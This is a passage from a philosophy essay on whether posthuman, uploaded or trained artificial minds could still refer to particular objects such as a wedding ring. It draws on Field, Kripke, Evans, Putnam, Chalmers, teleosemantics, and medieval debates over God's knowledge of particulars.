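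In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. In Newton's physics, momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. In the example, the momentum is 0.75 (in kilograms times the speed of light), whereas rest mass times velocity gives only 0.6. But in Newton's physics a body's mass is also the same for all observers, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. Each candidate satisfies one principle and violates the other, and Field saw no good reason to prefer either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that Newton's "mass" partially refers to both.

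Partial reference, or partial denotation, still lets us say whether many of a Newtonian's claims were true. A sentence is true if it comes out true whichever quantity we substitute for "mass", false if it comes out false for both, and otherwise neither. So a Newtonian is right if he says that the body in the example has a mass of more than half a kilogram, and wrong if he says that its mass is 3 kilograms. If he says that it is 1.25 kilograms, his claim is neither true nor false.

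At everyday speeds the difference hardly matters. If you throw a 5-gram ring across the kitchen at 10 metres per second, its two masses differ by about three millionths of a billionth of a gram. This helps explain why physicists agree that classical mechanics is a limiting case of relativity, as Rivadulla (2004) notes in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*. We also shouldn't expect every theoretical term to split like this. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) grants that it is often unclear which assumptions define a theoretical term, but argues that this does not normally make its reference indeterminate.

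Field's account weakens the first premise a little, since a term may turn out never to have had a single reference to keep. But it doesn't support the view that posthumans would lose the ability to think about human things. In the example, the posthuman is in the position of the relativist, who can pick out both of the quantities that Newton couldn't separate and can say which of his sentences were true of each.

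Some terms pose a harder problem than "mass". Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well and named it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with the phlogiston removed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that what the phrase referred to depended on how Priestley was using it. When he used it for whatever was left after phlogiston was removed from air, it referred to nothing. But when he reported how it felt to breathe the gas he had made, it referred to that gas, which was oxygen. A modern chemist can therefore learn about oxygen from Priestley's notes by working out what he was referring to each time.

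A posthuman might come to regard marriage as we regard phlogiston, and decide that the kind of bond humans believed in never existed and that "wedding ring", defined as a sign of that bond, applied to nothing. If Kitcher's approach is right, the posthuman could still read "she left her wedding ring by the sink" and know which piece of metal the writer meant.

Incommensurability also doesn't prevent someone from learning the old language. Kuhn later explained that he meant the lack of a common language into which both theories could be fully translated. This rules out using a manual to substitute sentences mechanically, but a historian can still learn to read phlogiston chemistry in its own terms.

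### Ways the chain can fail

Gareth Evans raised a case in which a name changed its reference although nobody meant to change it. "Madagascar" was originally a local name for part of mainland Africa. Marco Polo heard it, took it to be the island's name, and used it that way, believing he was following local usage. Everyone now follows Marco Polo. If an unbroken chain and an intention to follow earlier speakers were enough to fix reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland. Noonan describes Evans's target as the causal theory one would extract from Kripke, though Kripke himself accepted that a chain can continue without preserving reference.

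Kripke replies that people use names mainly to communicate with one another, so the general intention to talk about the island now outweighs any distant link with the original speakers. Evans holds instead that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, and nearly all the information we associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island.

Both answers are a problem for the third premise, because a posthuman could inherit a word and not notice that its reference had shifted. A mind that lasts for a hundred thousand years would have many opportunities for mistakes like Marco Polo's. But we can still refer to the mainland region, even though we have lost its old name, as "the place that the name used to stand for", as long as some record of the earlier use survives. A posthuman with good records could do the same.

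Baptisms raise another difficulty. Somebody who points at a ring and says "gold" is pointing at gold, but also at metal, jewellery and a small round thing. Pointing alone doesn't settle which kind the word names. The usual reply is that the speaker has at least a rough description in mind, such as "this metal", so the causal theory has to include part of its rival, the description theory. Norton reports that Sankey defends a combination of the two. Others appeal to reference magnetism, the idea that some kinds are easier to refer to than others because of what the world is like.

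A posthuman that inherits the word "gold" doesn't have to perform the baptism again, because human speakers have already settled what the word applies to, though perhaps not completely. Suppose posthuman physicists find two substances in what we call gold that no human instrument could tell apart. Kripke says that after a discovery like this, people sometimes declare that there are two kinds of gold and sometimes drop the word. Our word might then turn out to have partially referred to both substances, as Newton's "mass" partially referred to two quantities.

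Kripke also requires that a person who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Would a posthuman have the required intention? If this required an explicit thought about reference, small children would fail the condition too, yet they learn names all the time. It seems enough for the learner to continue the name's existing use rather than start a new one. A machine might read "Gödel" in an old library, add what it later learns about him to the same entry, and correct the entry when its sources conflict. It would then seem to be treating the name as already having a bearer.

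Even this may not guarantee reference. Kripke describes a teacher who picks the name "George Smith" at random and tells a class that George Smith squared the circle. The teacher's neighbour happens to have that name. The children now have a name and a causal chain that leads back to the neighbour, but Kripke doubts that they have a false belief about him. A posthuman that skimmed a billion human names from a database might be in the children's position with respect to most of them.

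### Chomsky's doubt

Chomsky questions the assumption, shared by all these replies, that words refer to objects. As D'Ambrosio (2017) reports in *Semantic Verbs Are Intensional Transitives*, Chomsky holds that a word picks out an object only relative to a very detailed context, which includes the speaker's interests, beliefs and desires, and that often there is no suitable object even then. His best-known example is "London". People can say that London is so ugly and polluted that it should be demolished and rebuilt a hundred miles away. It is hard to think of one object that is a set of buildings, has dirty air and could survive being demolished and moved.

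D'Ambrosio replies that "refers to" has two readings, as "is looking for" does. If John is looking for the fountain of youth, it doesn't follow that there is one. If he is looking for a business partner, he may have a particular person in mind or may be willing to take anyone suitable. On one reading of "refers to", a word can refer to something without being related to any object, which fits Chomsky's view. On the other, reference is a relation to an actual thing. D'Ambrosio argues that both readings are legitimate, so Chomsky's opponents can keep the second for cases where a suitable object exists, as seems to be true of a ring on a table.

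If Chomsky is right, humans don't refer to the ring through a relation between a word and an object, so posthumans have no such relation to lose. But his view would still make it harder for posthumans to talk about the ring. If what we talk about depends on fine details of our interests, then a mind that inherited the word "ring" through a chain of use, but had nothing like those interests, might not have inherited a way of talking about the ring.

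### The ring's owner after many decades

The argument best fits a posthuman who began as a human and was gradually enhanced. Her ring has no name, but her memory can connect her later thoughts to it, as a chain of speakers connects a name to its bearer. At thirty she thinks that the ring is a solid yellow object that her husband chose. Much later she knows a physics that no present-day human could follow, and has found out that his sister chose the ring. She will probably describe all this as learning about the ring, and Kripke's examples suggest that she is right. She never decides to use the thought for something else, the way Kripke reuses the name "Napoleon" for an aardvark.

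Even if no single enhancement breaks the connection, a thousand of them might, because small errors can add up. Suppose a jeweller once cleaned the ring and gave her back the wrong one. For the first few weeks, when she thinks "my ring is getting scratched", she is probably still thinking about the ring she was married with, and is mistaken about it. After she has worn the replacement for a hundred and fifty years, her thought is more likely to be about that ring, as "Madagascar" is now about the island. But the same thing could happen to a person with no enhancements, and a better memory should make it less likely. If she finds the jeweller's records, she can start thinking about the first ring again.

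She can go on relying on others for the meaning of "wedding ring" as long as she lives among people who marry. If she moved permanently to a community that used the words differently, her own use might slowly change to match theirs.

Even if a posthuman's words keep their reference, her concepts may change. Kripke notes that a blind man can use the word "light" for the same phenomenon as sighted people, but that he seems to have lost a great deal, perhaps enough for us to say that he has a different concept. If her enhancements left her unable to feel bound to anybody, she could still refer to wedding rings and tell them from other rings more reliably than any jeweller, but she might understand what they are for only as the blind man understands light.

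## Uploaded, relocated and newly made minds

A woman whose mind changes over a thousand years can still live in a house with metal rings in it. An upload might spend those years in a virtual world without any, and a mind built from scratch might never have come across one. If externalists are right, these differences could affect what either mind can think about.

### Oscar wakes up on Twin Earth

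In 1988 Tyler Burge discussed a thinker whose surroundings change without his knowledge, and Paul Boghossian took up the case a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a version in which a secret government operative moves a sleeping man called Oscar to Twin Earth. On his first morning there, Oscar asks for "water", meaning H₂O, and gets XYZ. But he keeps using the word around XYZ, among neighbours who have always used it to mean XYZ. Externalists often say that his word, and the thoughts he expresses with it, eventually come to be about XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar can't detect it by reflection, because nothing looks or feels different to him.

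Something similar could happen on Earth. Americans call "endive" what the British call "chicory", and vice versa. An American who moves to London and can't tell the two vegetables apart may come to mean a different one by "chicory" without ever finding out.

It is hard to say when a slow switch is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Jane Heal points out that in his first few days in the new place, Oscar would explain what he means by "water" by listing samples from both places, such as what he bathed in last week and what is in this glass. On Putnam's account, we decide what else counts as water by comparing it with samples that we remember and can find again. Heal concludes that the switch happens as samples from the new place replace the old ones in these comparisons.

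Philosophers also disagree about which concept of water Oscar ends up with. He may lose his old concept and have only the new one. He may keep both, so that "water" means H₂O when he talks about his childhood and XYZ when he asks a waiter for a glass. His new concept may cover both liquids. Or there may be no fact about which liquid he means.

### The upload and the simulated ring

Suppose someone copies the ring's owner into a computer when she is forty, and the copy wakes up in a simulation of her own house without knowing it. Copying alone probably doesn't change what the copy's thoughts are about. Her memory of the ring comes from the original woman's memory, which came from the ring. Similarly, a monk's copy of a chronicle is still about the king in the original.

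A ring-shaped thing is lying on the simulated kitchen table, and the upload thinks, "There's my gold ring." *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) describes a similar case, in which a man who has spent one day in a simulation seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble. He believes he is in a casino there, but he is in a laboratory in Tucson. Chalmers says his belief is false, because the world where he has lived most of his life anchors his conception of reality, so he is thinking of the Las Vegas outside the simulation. In the same way, the upload is thinking of her metal ring, and she is wrong about where it is.

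Three centuries later, she has worn the simulated ring, had it resized and shown it to simulated jewellers. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers argues that we should treat a simulated Earth roughly as externalists treat Twin Earth. On his view, a mind that has always lived in a simulation refers to the simulated things around it. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has a bald body in a vat, but Chalmers says Neo is right when he thinks "I have hair", because his concept of hair refers to virtual hair.

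The upload's life falls somewhere between Neo's and the one-day visitor's. If we took "most of his life" literally, her thoughts would switch to being about simulated things on her eightieth birthday, forty years after the copying. Chalmers offers no such formula, and Heal's point about samples suggests that different words would switch at different times. "Ring" might switch long before "volcano" if she handles a simulated ring every day and has never been near a simulated volcano.

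This assumes there are virtual rings for her to think about. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual ring would then be a pattern of bits in a computer, though there may be no exact set of bits that is the ring. He makes a similar point about chairs, which exist even if no exact part of the quantum wavefunction is the chair.

*Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* defends the opposite view, that virtual objects are fictions. If so, the upload's thoughts have less to switch to. Someone who reads Sherlock Holmes stories every night for fifty years doesn't start to mean fictional pipes by "pipe". But the upload believes she is handling a pipe, and something in the computer regularly causes that belief. Her word "pipe" might end up referring to nothing, like the chemists' word "phlogiston".

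### Gold, this ring and wedding rings

The upload's thoughts may not all change together. Chalmers thinks that words such as "hair" and "Tucson" depend for their reference on the speaker's surroundings, whereas "friend" and "action" mean the same inside a simulation as outside. Chalmers, in *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, gives "zero" as another word that doesn't vary. His distinction applies differently to the gold, the particular ring and the wedding ring:

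- "Gold" behaves like "hair". After long enough, it picks out whatever makes up the yellow metal in the simulation.
- Her thought of the particular ring behaves like "Tucson", which is a name for one place. The simulated ring gradually takes over from the metal one, as a jeweller's replacement might.
- "Wedding ring" may behave more like "friend". If she marries another upload and they exchange virtual rings, it is natural to say that they are wearing wedding rings.

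Chalmers says in an interview for Disegno's *Design for the Real World ᵥ* that an e-book is a genuine book, and that a wedding ring, like a book, doesn't seem to need a particular material. *The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds* (2019) argues that many virtual objects are social objects, which don't depend on data structures to exist.

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, disputes Chalmers's similar claim about virtual calculators, arguing that virtual reality always implements only some of its source material. A virtual wedding ring, for example, might leave no mark on the finger and be impossible to lose down a drain. But this matters only if a wedding ring must have the missing features, and silicone wedding rings already lack many features of gold ones.

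So "wedding ring" might apply to both kinds of ring without any switch. But Chalmers adds the condition that the speaker isn't deferring to others, and people often do defer about what counts as a wedding ring.

### Children of the simulation

An upload has a past outside the simulation, but any children it raises there do not. They are in something like the position of the brain in a vat, which Hilary Putnam discussed in 1981. The brain has spent its whole life connected to a computer that supplies all its experience. Putnam argued that it could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat". The argument goes roughly like this:

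1. A thought refers to things that the thinker is causally connected to in the right way.
2. The brain's thoughts about "brains" and "vats" are connected in that way to things in the computer, not to biological brains and laboratory vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking that it is a simulated brain in a simulated vat.
4. It isn't one, so the thought is false.

By the same reasoning, a mind raised in the simulation could not use "ring" to think about metal rings. Chalmers finds this kind of argument inconclusive because a causal theory requires a causal connection but doesn't specify which kind is enough. The upload's children have some connection to metal rings. Whoever designed the virtual rings presumably modelled them on metal ones, and the children's parents learned the word from people who wore metal rings. Putnam's brain in a vat had no such connection,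 since he supposed that its machinery arose by chance. The children might therefore refer to metal rings by deferring to their parents, at least while the parents' word still refers to metal rings.

Even a mind with no connection of this kind could describe things it cannot refer to by name. Chalmers points out that the brain can still truly think that its experiences come from a computer simulation, because he takes "computer" to mean the same inside the simulation and outside it. The brain could also suppose that people outside the simulation marry and wear tokens of marriage. It would then be thinking of wedding rings in general, though it could not pick out the particular ring in the kitchen.

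### Memory, records and contact

Oscar's situation depends on nobody telling him about the move. An upload that knows it is in a simulation can use "my old ring" for the metal ring and "this ring" for the simulated one, just as an American in London who has learned what the British mean by "chicory" can order either salad.

Oscar's memories are of limited help in working out what he means by "water." Suppose he says that water is all he drinks now, but that many years ago he drank water with gin in it. His first "water" seems to mean XYZ, because that is what he drinks now. If he uses the word in the same sense both times, he is also saying, falsely, that he used to drink XYZ with gin. But Heal notes that we could just as well start with the second "water." He uses it to report a memory of H₂O, so perhaps the first one means H₂O too, and he is wrong about what he drinks now.

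An upload might say, "Rings never tarnish here, but the one my mother wore did." This makes good sense if "ring" covers both the rings in the upload's new environment and the one its mother wore, which slightly supports that interpretation.

Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting a speaker by her current surroundings unless something overrides this. He thinks an intention to report a particular event from before the move is enough to override it if she would also reject the new interpretation on learning what had happened. An upload who wonders what became of the ring her husband put on her finger would almost certainly reject the suggestion that she meant a pattern of bits.

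Records can help too, because they have causal histories of their own. A photograph of the metal ring taken before the copying is still a photograph of that ring three centuries later, even if it hangs on a simulated wall. Continued contact would help more, because metal rings would stay among her samples. If the upload could look into the real kitchen through a camera once a month and move things there with a robotic arm, she would probably develop separate words for metal rings and simulated ones.

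### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson raised the case of a mind with no history. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes the passage, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson says it can't recognise his friends, because it never met them, and he doesn't see how it can mean anything or have any thoughts.

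*Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012), following Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, points out that this is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own account of interpretation. On that account, what speakers mean is what an interpreter could work out from their behaviour and surroundings, and an interpreter who met Swampman would have no special trouble understanding him.

Davidson's claims are easier to accept about a replica's apparent memories than about its later thoughts. Suppose the lightning replicates the ring's owner instead. The replica seems to remember leaving the ring by the sink, but she has never seen it. It is hard to see why her apparent memory would be about that ring rather than an identical one in somebody else's kitchen. But once she picks the ring up and tries it on, it is much harder to believe that she has no thoughts about it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*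 takes a middle position, on which causal connections matter but Swampman either has contentful states or will have them very soon.

### Content from a history of success

Teleosemantics, whose founders include Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explains what a mental state represents by its function, and explains that function by a history of selection or learning. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the theory with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They look up when they hear the eagle alarm and run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, which here is the monkey that hears the call and responds. Looking up helps the consumer survive if an eagle is nearby, so the call represents an eagle. The call still represents an eagle when a nervous monkey gives it because of a falling branch, so we can call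 that alarm a mistake.

Natural selection hasn't had time to produce a mechanism for thinking about wedding rings, so a teleosemanticist has to explain thoughts about them partly through learning. Swampman has neither evolved nor learned, so on this theory his internal states have no functions and represent nothing. Many critics regard this as absurd.

Papineau replies in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that teleosemantics is a scientific reduction, like the identification of water with H₂O. We don't give up chemistry just because XYZ strikes us as water, so he thinks we needn't give up teleosemantics just because Swampman strikes us as a thinker. Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. If a needle on the copy's dashboard didn't move with the fuel level, it would be odd to call the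 needle broken, because nobody had put it there to measure fuel.

Several teleosemanticists also say that Swampman is irrelevant because he is fictitious and their theory concerns real organisms. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this reply fails because a similar argument can be made without a fictitious creature. The reply is also of limited use for questions about posthumans, since none exist yet.

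### Training and design in place of evolution

The makers of a mind built from scratch can give it the history that Swampman lacks. Suppose engineers build a household robot with random settings. A camera affects one of its internal states, and that state steers an arm. When someone asks for a ring, a training program strengthens the settings that led the arm to bring one and weakens those that led it to bring a bottle cap. After a million trials, the robot has the state because that state guided the arm to rings, much as the monkeys have the eagle alarm because it made them look up when there were eagles. A teleosemanticist can then say that the state represents a ring, and that the robot has made a mistake if it fetches a washer.

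Functions may also come from design. A fuel gauge's function is to measure fuel because somebody installed it for that purpose. Training on human language might also connect a machine to the causal chain of human word use, as Millière suggests in a 2024 passage that *Externalist view of linguistic reference, after Putnam (1975) and Burge (1979)* quotes.

The content a state gets from training depends on what the training rewarded. If the program gave points for anything small and shiny, the state may represent small shiny things. If the robot practised only in a simulated kitchen, its state may still represent virtual rings when it first enters a real kitchen, which would be the reverse of the upload's situation.

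A critic can object that the history makes no difference to what the robot can do now. Suppose a random number generator produces the same settings on its first attempt, and somebody installs them in a second robot. Both robots fetch rings equally well, but on a strict teleosemantic view only the trained one has a state that represents rings. Now suppose the laboratory had instead run the generator billions of times and kept the one result that fetched rings. That would be a kind of selection, so a teleosemanticist might say that this robot represents rings too. It seems strange that a robot's ability to think about rings should depend on how many failed results the laboratory discarded.

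### Losing a thought without noticing

If reference depends on the samples a thinker lives among, a posthuman's thoughts would gradually stop referring to the things they were once about, and for centuries it might be unclear whether its "ring" thoughts were about metal or bits. Teleosemantics, which ties a thought's content to its function, makes reference more stable. An eye still has the function of seeing when its owner moves into a dark cave, and an upload's mental state would likewise keep its old function until new learning gave it another.

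A sudden loss would require something like the lightning in the swamp. Suppose a power surge wipes a hyperplastic agent's memory of the ring, and random noise happens to write an identical pattern in its place. On Davidson's view, and on teleosemantics, the new pattern is not a memory of the ring, even though the agent is physically the same as before the surge.

Internalists, who think content depends only on what is inside the thinker, would say neither the upload nor the agent has lost any content. Chalmers partly agrees, because he thinks one dimension of content varies with the thinker's surroundings and another does not. When Oscar and his twin each think that water is wet, they share the thought that, roughly, the watery-looking stuff is wet. However many centuries pass, the upload could still share with her original the thought that the ring-looking thing is yellow.

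On externalist theories, the thinker might not notice a slow switch. Burge points out that if the upload thinks "I am thinking, with this very thought, that my ring is gold", she can't be wrong, because making this judgment means having the thought. But the judgment is true both before and after a switch, so she can't use it to find out whether one has happened.

Boghossian argued that slow switching raises a deeper problem about self-knowledge. If Oscar forgets nothing, he should still know later whatever he knew earlier. After the switch he has forgotten nothing, but he doesn't know what he used to think about water, so it seems he never knew it. Some philosophers reject the assumption about memory and say people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. If they are right, an uploaded mind could preserve every memory bit for bit and still lose some of what it used to know.

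Learning about the switches may not be enough either. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a thinker who moves between Earth and Twin Earth several times, then learns about the moves but not their dates. He cannot tell whether last year's "water" thoughts were about water. A posthuman that could inspect every part of itself would have the same difficulty, because the relevant difference lies outside it. It would have to research its own past to find out where it had been and when, and which rings it had been dealing with at the time.

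## What it takes to think of one particular thing

Suppose a posthuman learns from its old records that it once owned exactly one wedding ring. It remembers nothing about the ring, but it can think, "Whichever ring that was, it must have been worth something." A woman who looks at the ring on her kitchen table and thinks, "That needs a polish," seems to be doing something different. She has a particular ring in mind, whereas the posthuman is thinking about whatever fits the description "the wedding ring I once owned."

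The owner's thought is object-directed. Philosophers usually call such thoughts singular, but Geirsson (2024) notes in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts* that they don't agree on what singular thought is.

One rough test is to ask what the thought would have been about if the facts had been different. Suppose you think the heaviest wedding ring in Portugal must be uncomfortable, and that ring belongs to a dentist in Porto. If a fisherman's ring had been heavier, your thought would have been about the fisherman's ring. But the dentist's thought about the ring on her table would still have been about that ring, however heavy other rings were.

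The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that you can't have a singular thought about something that doesn't exist. If the owner is hallucinating a ring, she has no such thought, though she may think she does. But you could wonder about the heaviest wedding ring in Portugal even if Portugal had no wedding rings.

Giving the thing a name doesn't obviously help. Gareth Evans proposed calling whoever invented the zip "Julius". Anyone who has read that sentence can say that Julius was clever, but it would be odd to claim that they have the inventor in mind. Chrisley explains in *Singular Terms and Reference* that Evans thought "Julius" refers to somebody, but that sentences containing it would express a thought even if nobody had invented the zip.

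### Russell's principle and mental files

Bertrand Russell held that nobody can make a judgement about a thing without knowing which thing the judgement is about. Evans called this Russell's principle and defended a demanding version of it in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He required discriminating knowledge, the ability to tell the thing apart from everything else. A thinker could have this by perceiving the thing now, by being able to recognise it on seeing it again, or by knowing some fact that is true of it alone.

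Evans used a case about two identical steel balls, which works just as well with rings. A man sees a ring in a shop window on Monday and an identical ring in another window on Tuesday. A blow to the head then wipes out all his memory of Monday. Years later he remembers a ring in a window, but not where or when he saw it. Evans held that the man is not thinking about Tuesday's ring, even though his memory comes from it, because nothing he knows or can do distinguishes it from Monday's.

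Few philosophers have followed Evans here. According to Gersel's *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, critics have repeatedly accused Evans of giving no argument for the requirement. Gersel thinks they have misread Evans, and that he was asking how complex a thinker's abilities must be before it can think about an objective world at all, rather than trying to explain what fixes the reference of a thought.

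Tyler Burge objects that the requirement is "hardly self-evident". In a passage that Grush quotes in *Understanding Evans*, Burge says it is a case of the more general view that to use a concept, one must know a general criterion for what it applies to. For rings, this would mean knowing what makes a ring the same ring or a different one. But people who can easily follow a ring across a table may not know whether it would still be the same ring if a jeweller melted it down and recast it.

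The requirement looks even stricter when applied to names. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, points out that Evans agreed it is easy to learn to use a name to refer to somebody. If learning the name also let you think about its bearer, thinking about somebody would be easy too. *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle* discusses the bolder claim that you can entertain a proposition about a particular thing just by knowing what a sentence expressing it means. Some philosophers hold that being at the end of a causal chain of name users is enough for singular thought, but Geirsson argues that they haven't made their case.

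A popular middle position relies on mental files, an idea John Perry and François Recanati have developed in different ways. When you come across a ring, you open something like a file on it and add what you learn. The file is about the ring the information comes from, even if much of the information is wrong. On this view, the man with the head injury can be thinking about Tuesday's ring, because his file contains information from that ring and no other.

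Posthumans could probably satisfy most of these conditions. Evans's is the strictest, but a posthuman with good sensors could tell two rings apart by scratches that no jeweller would notice. It is most likely to fail a condition Robin Jeshion has suggested, that we open a file on a thing only if it matters to us in some way. People walk past thousands of pebbles on a beach without opening a file on any of them, and a posthuman might treat rings the same way. But it could open a file on a ring if it had a reason to, as people do with a pebble that has a hole in it.

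### The perfect mind and the eclipse

Long before anyone wrote about posthumans, philosophers disagreed about whether the greatest possible mind would think about particular things on Earth. Aristotle argued in *Metaphysics XII* that it wouldn't. He reasoned that thinking can't be the best of things in itself, since people can think the worst of thoughts, and there are some things "which it is better not to see than to see". So the best mind must think about the best object. If that object were something other than the mind, it would be more precious than the mind, and any change of object would be for the worse. Aristotle concluded that the divine mind thinks only about itself.

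In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that gods would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Presumably they would not need marriage either. He even told his readers to ignore anyone who advised them that, being human, they should think of human things.

Aristotle thinks it would be beneath a great mind to think about a ring, but he gives no reason to believe that such a mind would be unable to. Even his claim that it would be beneath the mind assumes that the mind is perfect, whereas a posthuman might improve by changing. And if a posthuman can think about a million things at once, thinking about a ring need not keep it from thinking about anything better.

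The Persian philosopher Avicenna, who died in 1037, took a less extreme position. He said that God does know particular things, but "in a universal way". His main example was an eclipse. The theologian al-Ghazali, in *Tahafut al-Falasifa (Incoherence of the Philosophers)*, explains it before attacking it. God knows that the sun and moon revolve, that their spheres cross at two points, and that an eclipse will follow a certain time after the sun passes one of them. God also knows how much of the sun the eclipse will cover and whether it will last one hour or two. All this is equally true before, during and after the eclipse. But God does not know that the eclipse is happening now. The argument goes roughly like this:

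1. Anyone who always knows whether an eclipse is happening now must know one thing before it, another during it and something else afterwards.
2. To know different things at different times is to change.
3. God never changes.
4. So God does not always know whether an eclipse is happening now.

Azadegan (2020), in *On the incompatibility of God's knowledge of particulars*, draws the consequence that Avicenna's God doesn't know what time it is.

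Avicenna also had an argument about place. Two men, Zaid and Amr, share the same human nature, so the intellect needs the senses to tell them apart. The senses do this by where each man is, because when we call somebody "this man" we mean that he is near us, far from us or in a certain direction. On this argument, God can't pick out one man in this way, because God isn't anywhere and so nothing is near God or in any direction from God.

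Scholars disagree about how much Avicenna's God knows about individual things. On Michael Marmura's influential reading, God knows things on Earth only as kinds, but knows each heavenly body individually because it is the only member of its kind. This God would know about rings but not about the ring in the kitchen. Kaukua (2022), in *Future contingency and God's knowledge of particulars in Avicenna*, argues from a less familiar text that God knows every individual through its complete causes. We can infer a person's fever from an infection in the veins, but we don't know what caused the infection, or what caused that, whereas God knows the whole series. Peter Adamson offers another interpretation, that knowing in a universal way means knowing by syllogism. Zadyousefi (2023) examines this interpretation in detail in *Adamson, Avicenna and God's knowledge of particulars*.

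Al-Ghazali took Avicenna's view to imply that God couldn't know whether Zaid had obeyed him, or even that Muhammad had proclaimed his prophecy. *Can God know particulars* quotes him calling the doctrine "out-and-out unbelief". He also argued against it. Suppose God gives us the knowledge that Zaid will arrive at sunrise tomorrow, and we keep that knowledge unchanged. At sunrise, al-Ghazali says, we will know by that same knowledge that Zaid is arriving now. Only our relation to the event has changed, as when somebody walks from your right side to your left while you stand still.

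This reply isn't convincing, because somebody locked in a cellar could know all night that Zaid would arrive at sunrise and still not know that he was arriving, unless they also knew that the sun had come up. Al-Ghazali's other reply is better. He asks why God shouldn't change. Avicenna and his followers already believed that the world is both eternal and changing, so they could hardly object that nothing eternal can change. Azadegan agrees that they should have given up God's changelessness instead of God's knowledge of what is happening.

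### Aquinas and the limits of description

Thomas Aquinas rejected the eclipse account for another reason. In *Whether God knows singular things* (CCEL edition), he considers someone who knows Socrates as a white man, or as the son of Sophroniscus. He says no combination of such descriptions gives us Socrates as this particular man, because his matter is what makes him this man. Aquinas holds that God knows things by causing them, and that God causes their matter as well as their form. He adds that a craftsman would know his products in the same way if he produced the whole thing; a jeweller, for example, shapes a ring but doesn't create its gold.

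In Thomistica's *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of another of his works, Aquinas also argues that a higher faculty usually covers more than a lower one. He gives the example of the imagination, which covers everything the five senses do, and concludes that God must know the individual things that humans know through their senses. If this were a general rule, a posthuman could think of anything that humans can. But dogs can recognise people's footprints by smell and humans can't, even though human minds are more powerful in most respects.

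Much of the dispute depends on features that only God is supposed to have. A posthuman can change, so it can find out that an eclipse has started. Aquinas held that God is simple, meaning without parts, and so must know both general truths and individual things through a single intellect. A posthuman can use one part of itself to work out the laws of planetary motion and another to watch a ring. Its sensors also have locations, even if they are spread over several continents, so a ring can be near one of them. A posthuman doesn't need Aquinas's solution, since it can look at the ring, and it couldn't use that solution anyway, because even if it assembled the ring atom by atom, it wouldn't have created the atoms.

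The worry about description does apply to posthumans. In 1979 David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that doesn't depend on who or where the knower is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. The example doesn't require the gods to be simple or changeless.

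Similarly, a posthuman might deduce from a complete physical description of the universe that a gold ring lies on a table in a certain kitchen. If only one ring fits that description, the posthuman knows a fact that is true of that ring alone, which Evans would count as discriminating knowledge. But if it doesn't know its own place in the universe, it can't tell whether the ring is a metre away or in another galaxy. It couldn't pick the ring up, or think "this one". A camera in the right kitchen would solve the problem, as long as the posthuman knew which camera the pictures came from.

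### Husserl on what even God could see

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, claimed in *Ideas I* (1913) that even God could perceive a thing in space only through appearances, from one perspective or another. He was using God to stand for an ideal knower. When you see a ring, you see one side of it in a certain light, and there is always more to see. A pain, by contrast, has no far side that you might be missing. Husserl argued that if a mind could take in a ring completely and from no perspective, the ring would be present to it in the way that its own experiences are, and would therefore be part of that mind and not a thing in space.

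According to *Introduction to Husserl's Phenomenology*, we never perceive ourselves completely either, as long as we regard ourselves as part of nature.

If Husserl is right, a posthuman that perceives the ring must perceive it partially, as humans do. One objection is that a posthuman could surround the ring with a thousand cameras and see every side at once. Husserl could reply that these are a thousand perspectives, and that a closer look or a different light would still show something new. A scanner that recorded the position of every atom would be a harder case, because a table of positions doesn't show the ring from any particular side. He would probably say that a posthuman using the table would know about the ring without perceiving it.

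The last step of Husserl's argument is doubtful, though. He assumes that a mind could take in only its own experiences completely, and someone who believes God knows rings by creating them will reject this. In any case, the argument concerns perception, and perceiving the ring from one side doesn't stop its owner from thinking about the whole ring.

### A mind that runs a million times faster

A posthuman might be in the same kitchen as the ring but live at a very different speed. Suppose its mind ran a million times faster than a human one. If the owner left her ring on the table for an hour, it would lie there for about 114 years of the mind's time. Could the mind still keep track of it?

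Suppose the ring rolls off a table 75 centimetres high. It reaches the floor in about 0.39 seconds, or four and a half subjective days. An hour into the fall, by the mind's clock, the ring has dropped about six hundredths of a millimetre. If the owner cries out at a pitch of 200 hertz, each vibration of her voice lasts about 83 subjective minutes.

Seeing would be slow too. In each subjective second, a camera would collect only a millionth of the light it collects in an ordinary second, so the mind might have to wait for a clear picture. But astronomers can think about a particular faint galaxy even when they need hours to collect its light, and people can think about a particular glacier without seeing it move.

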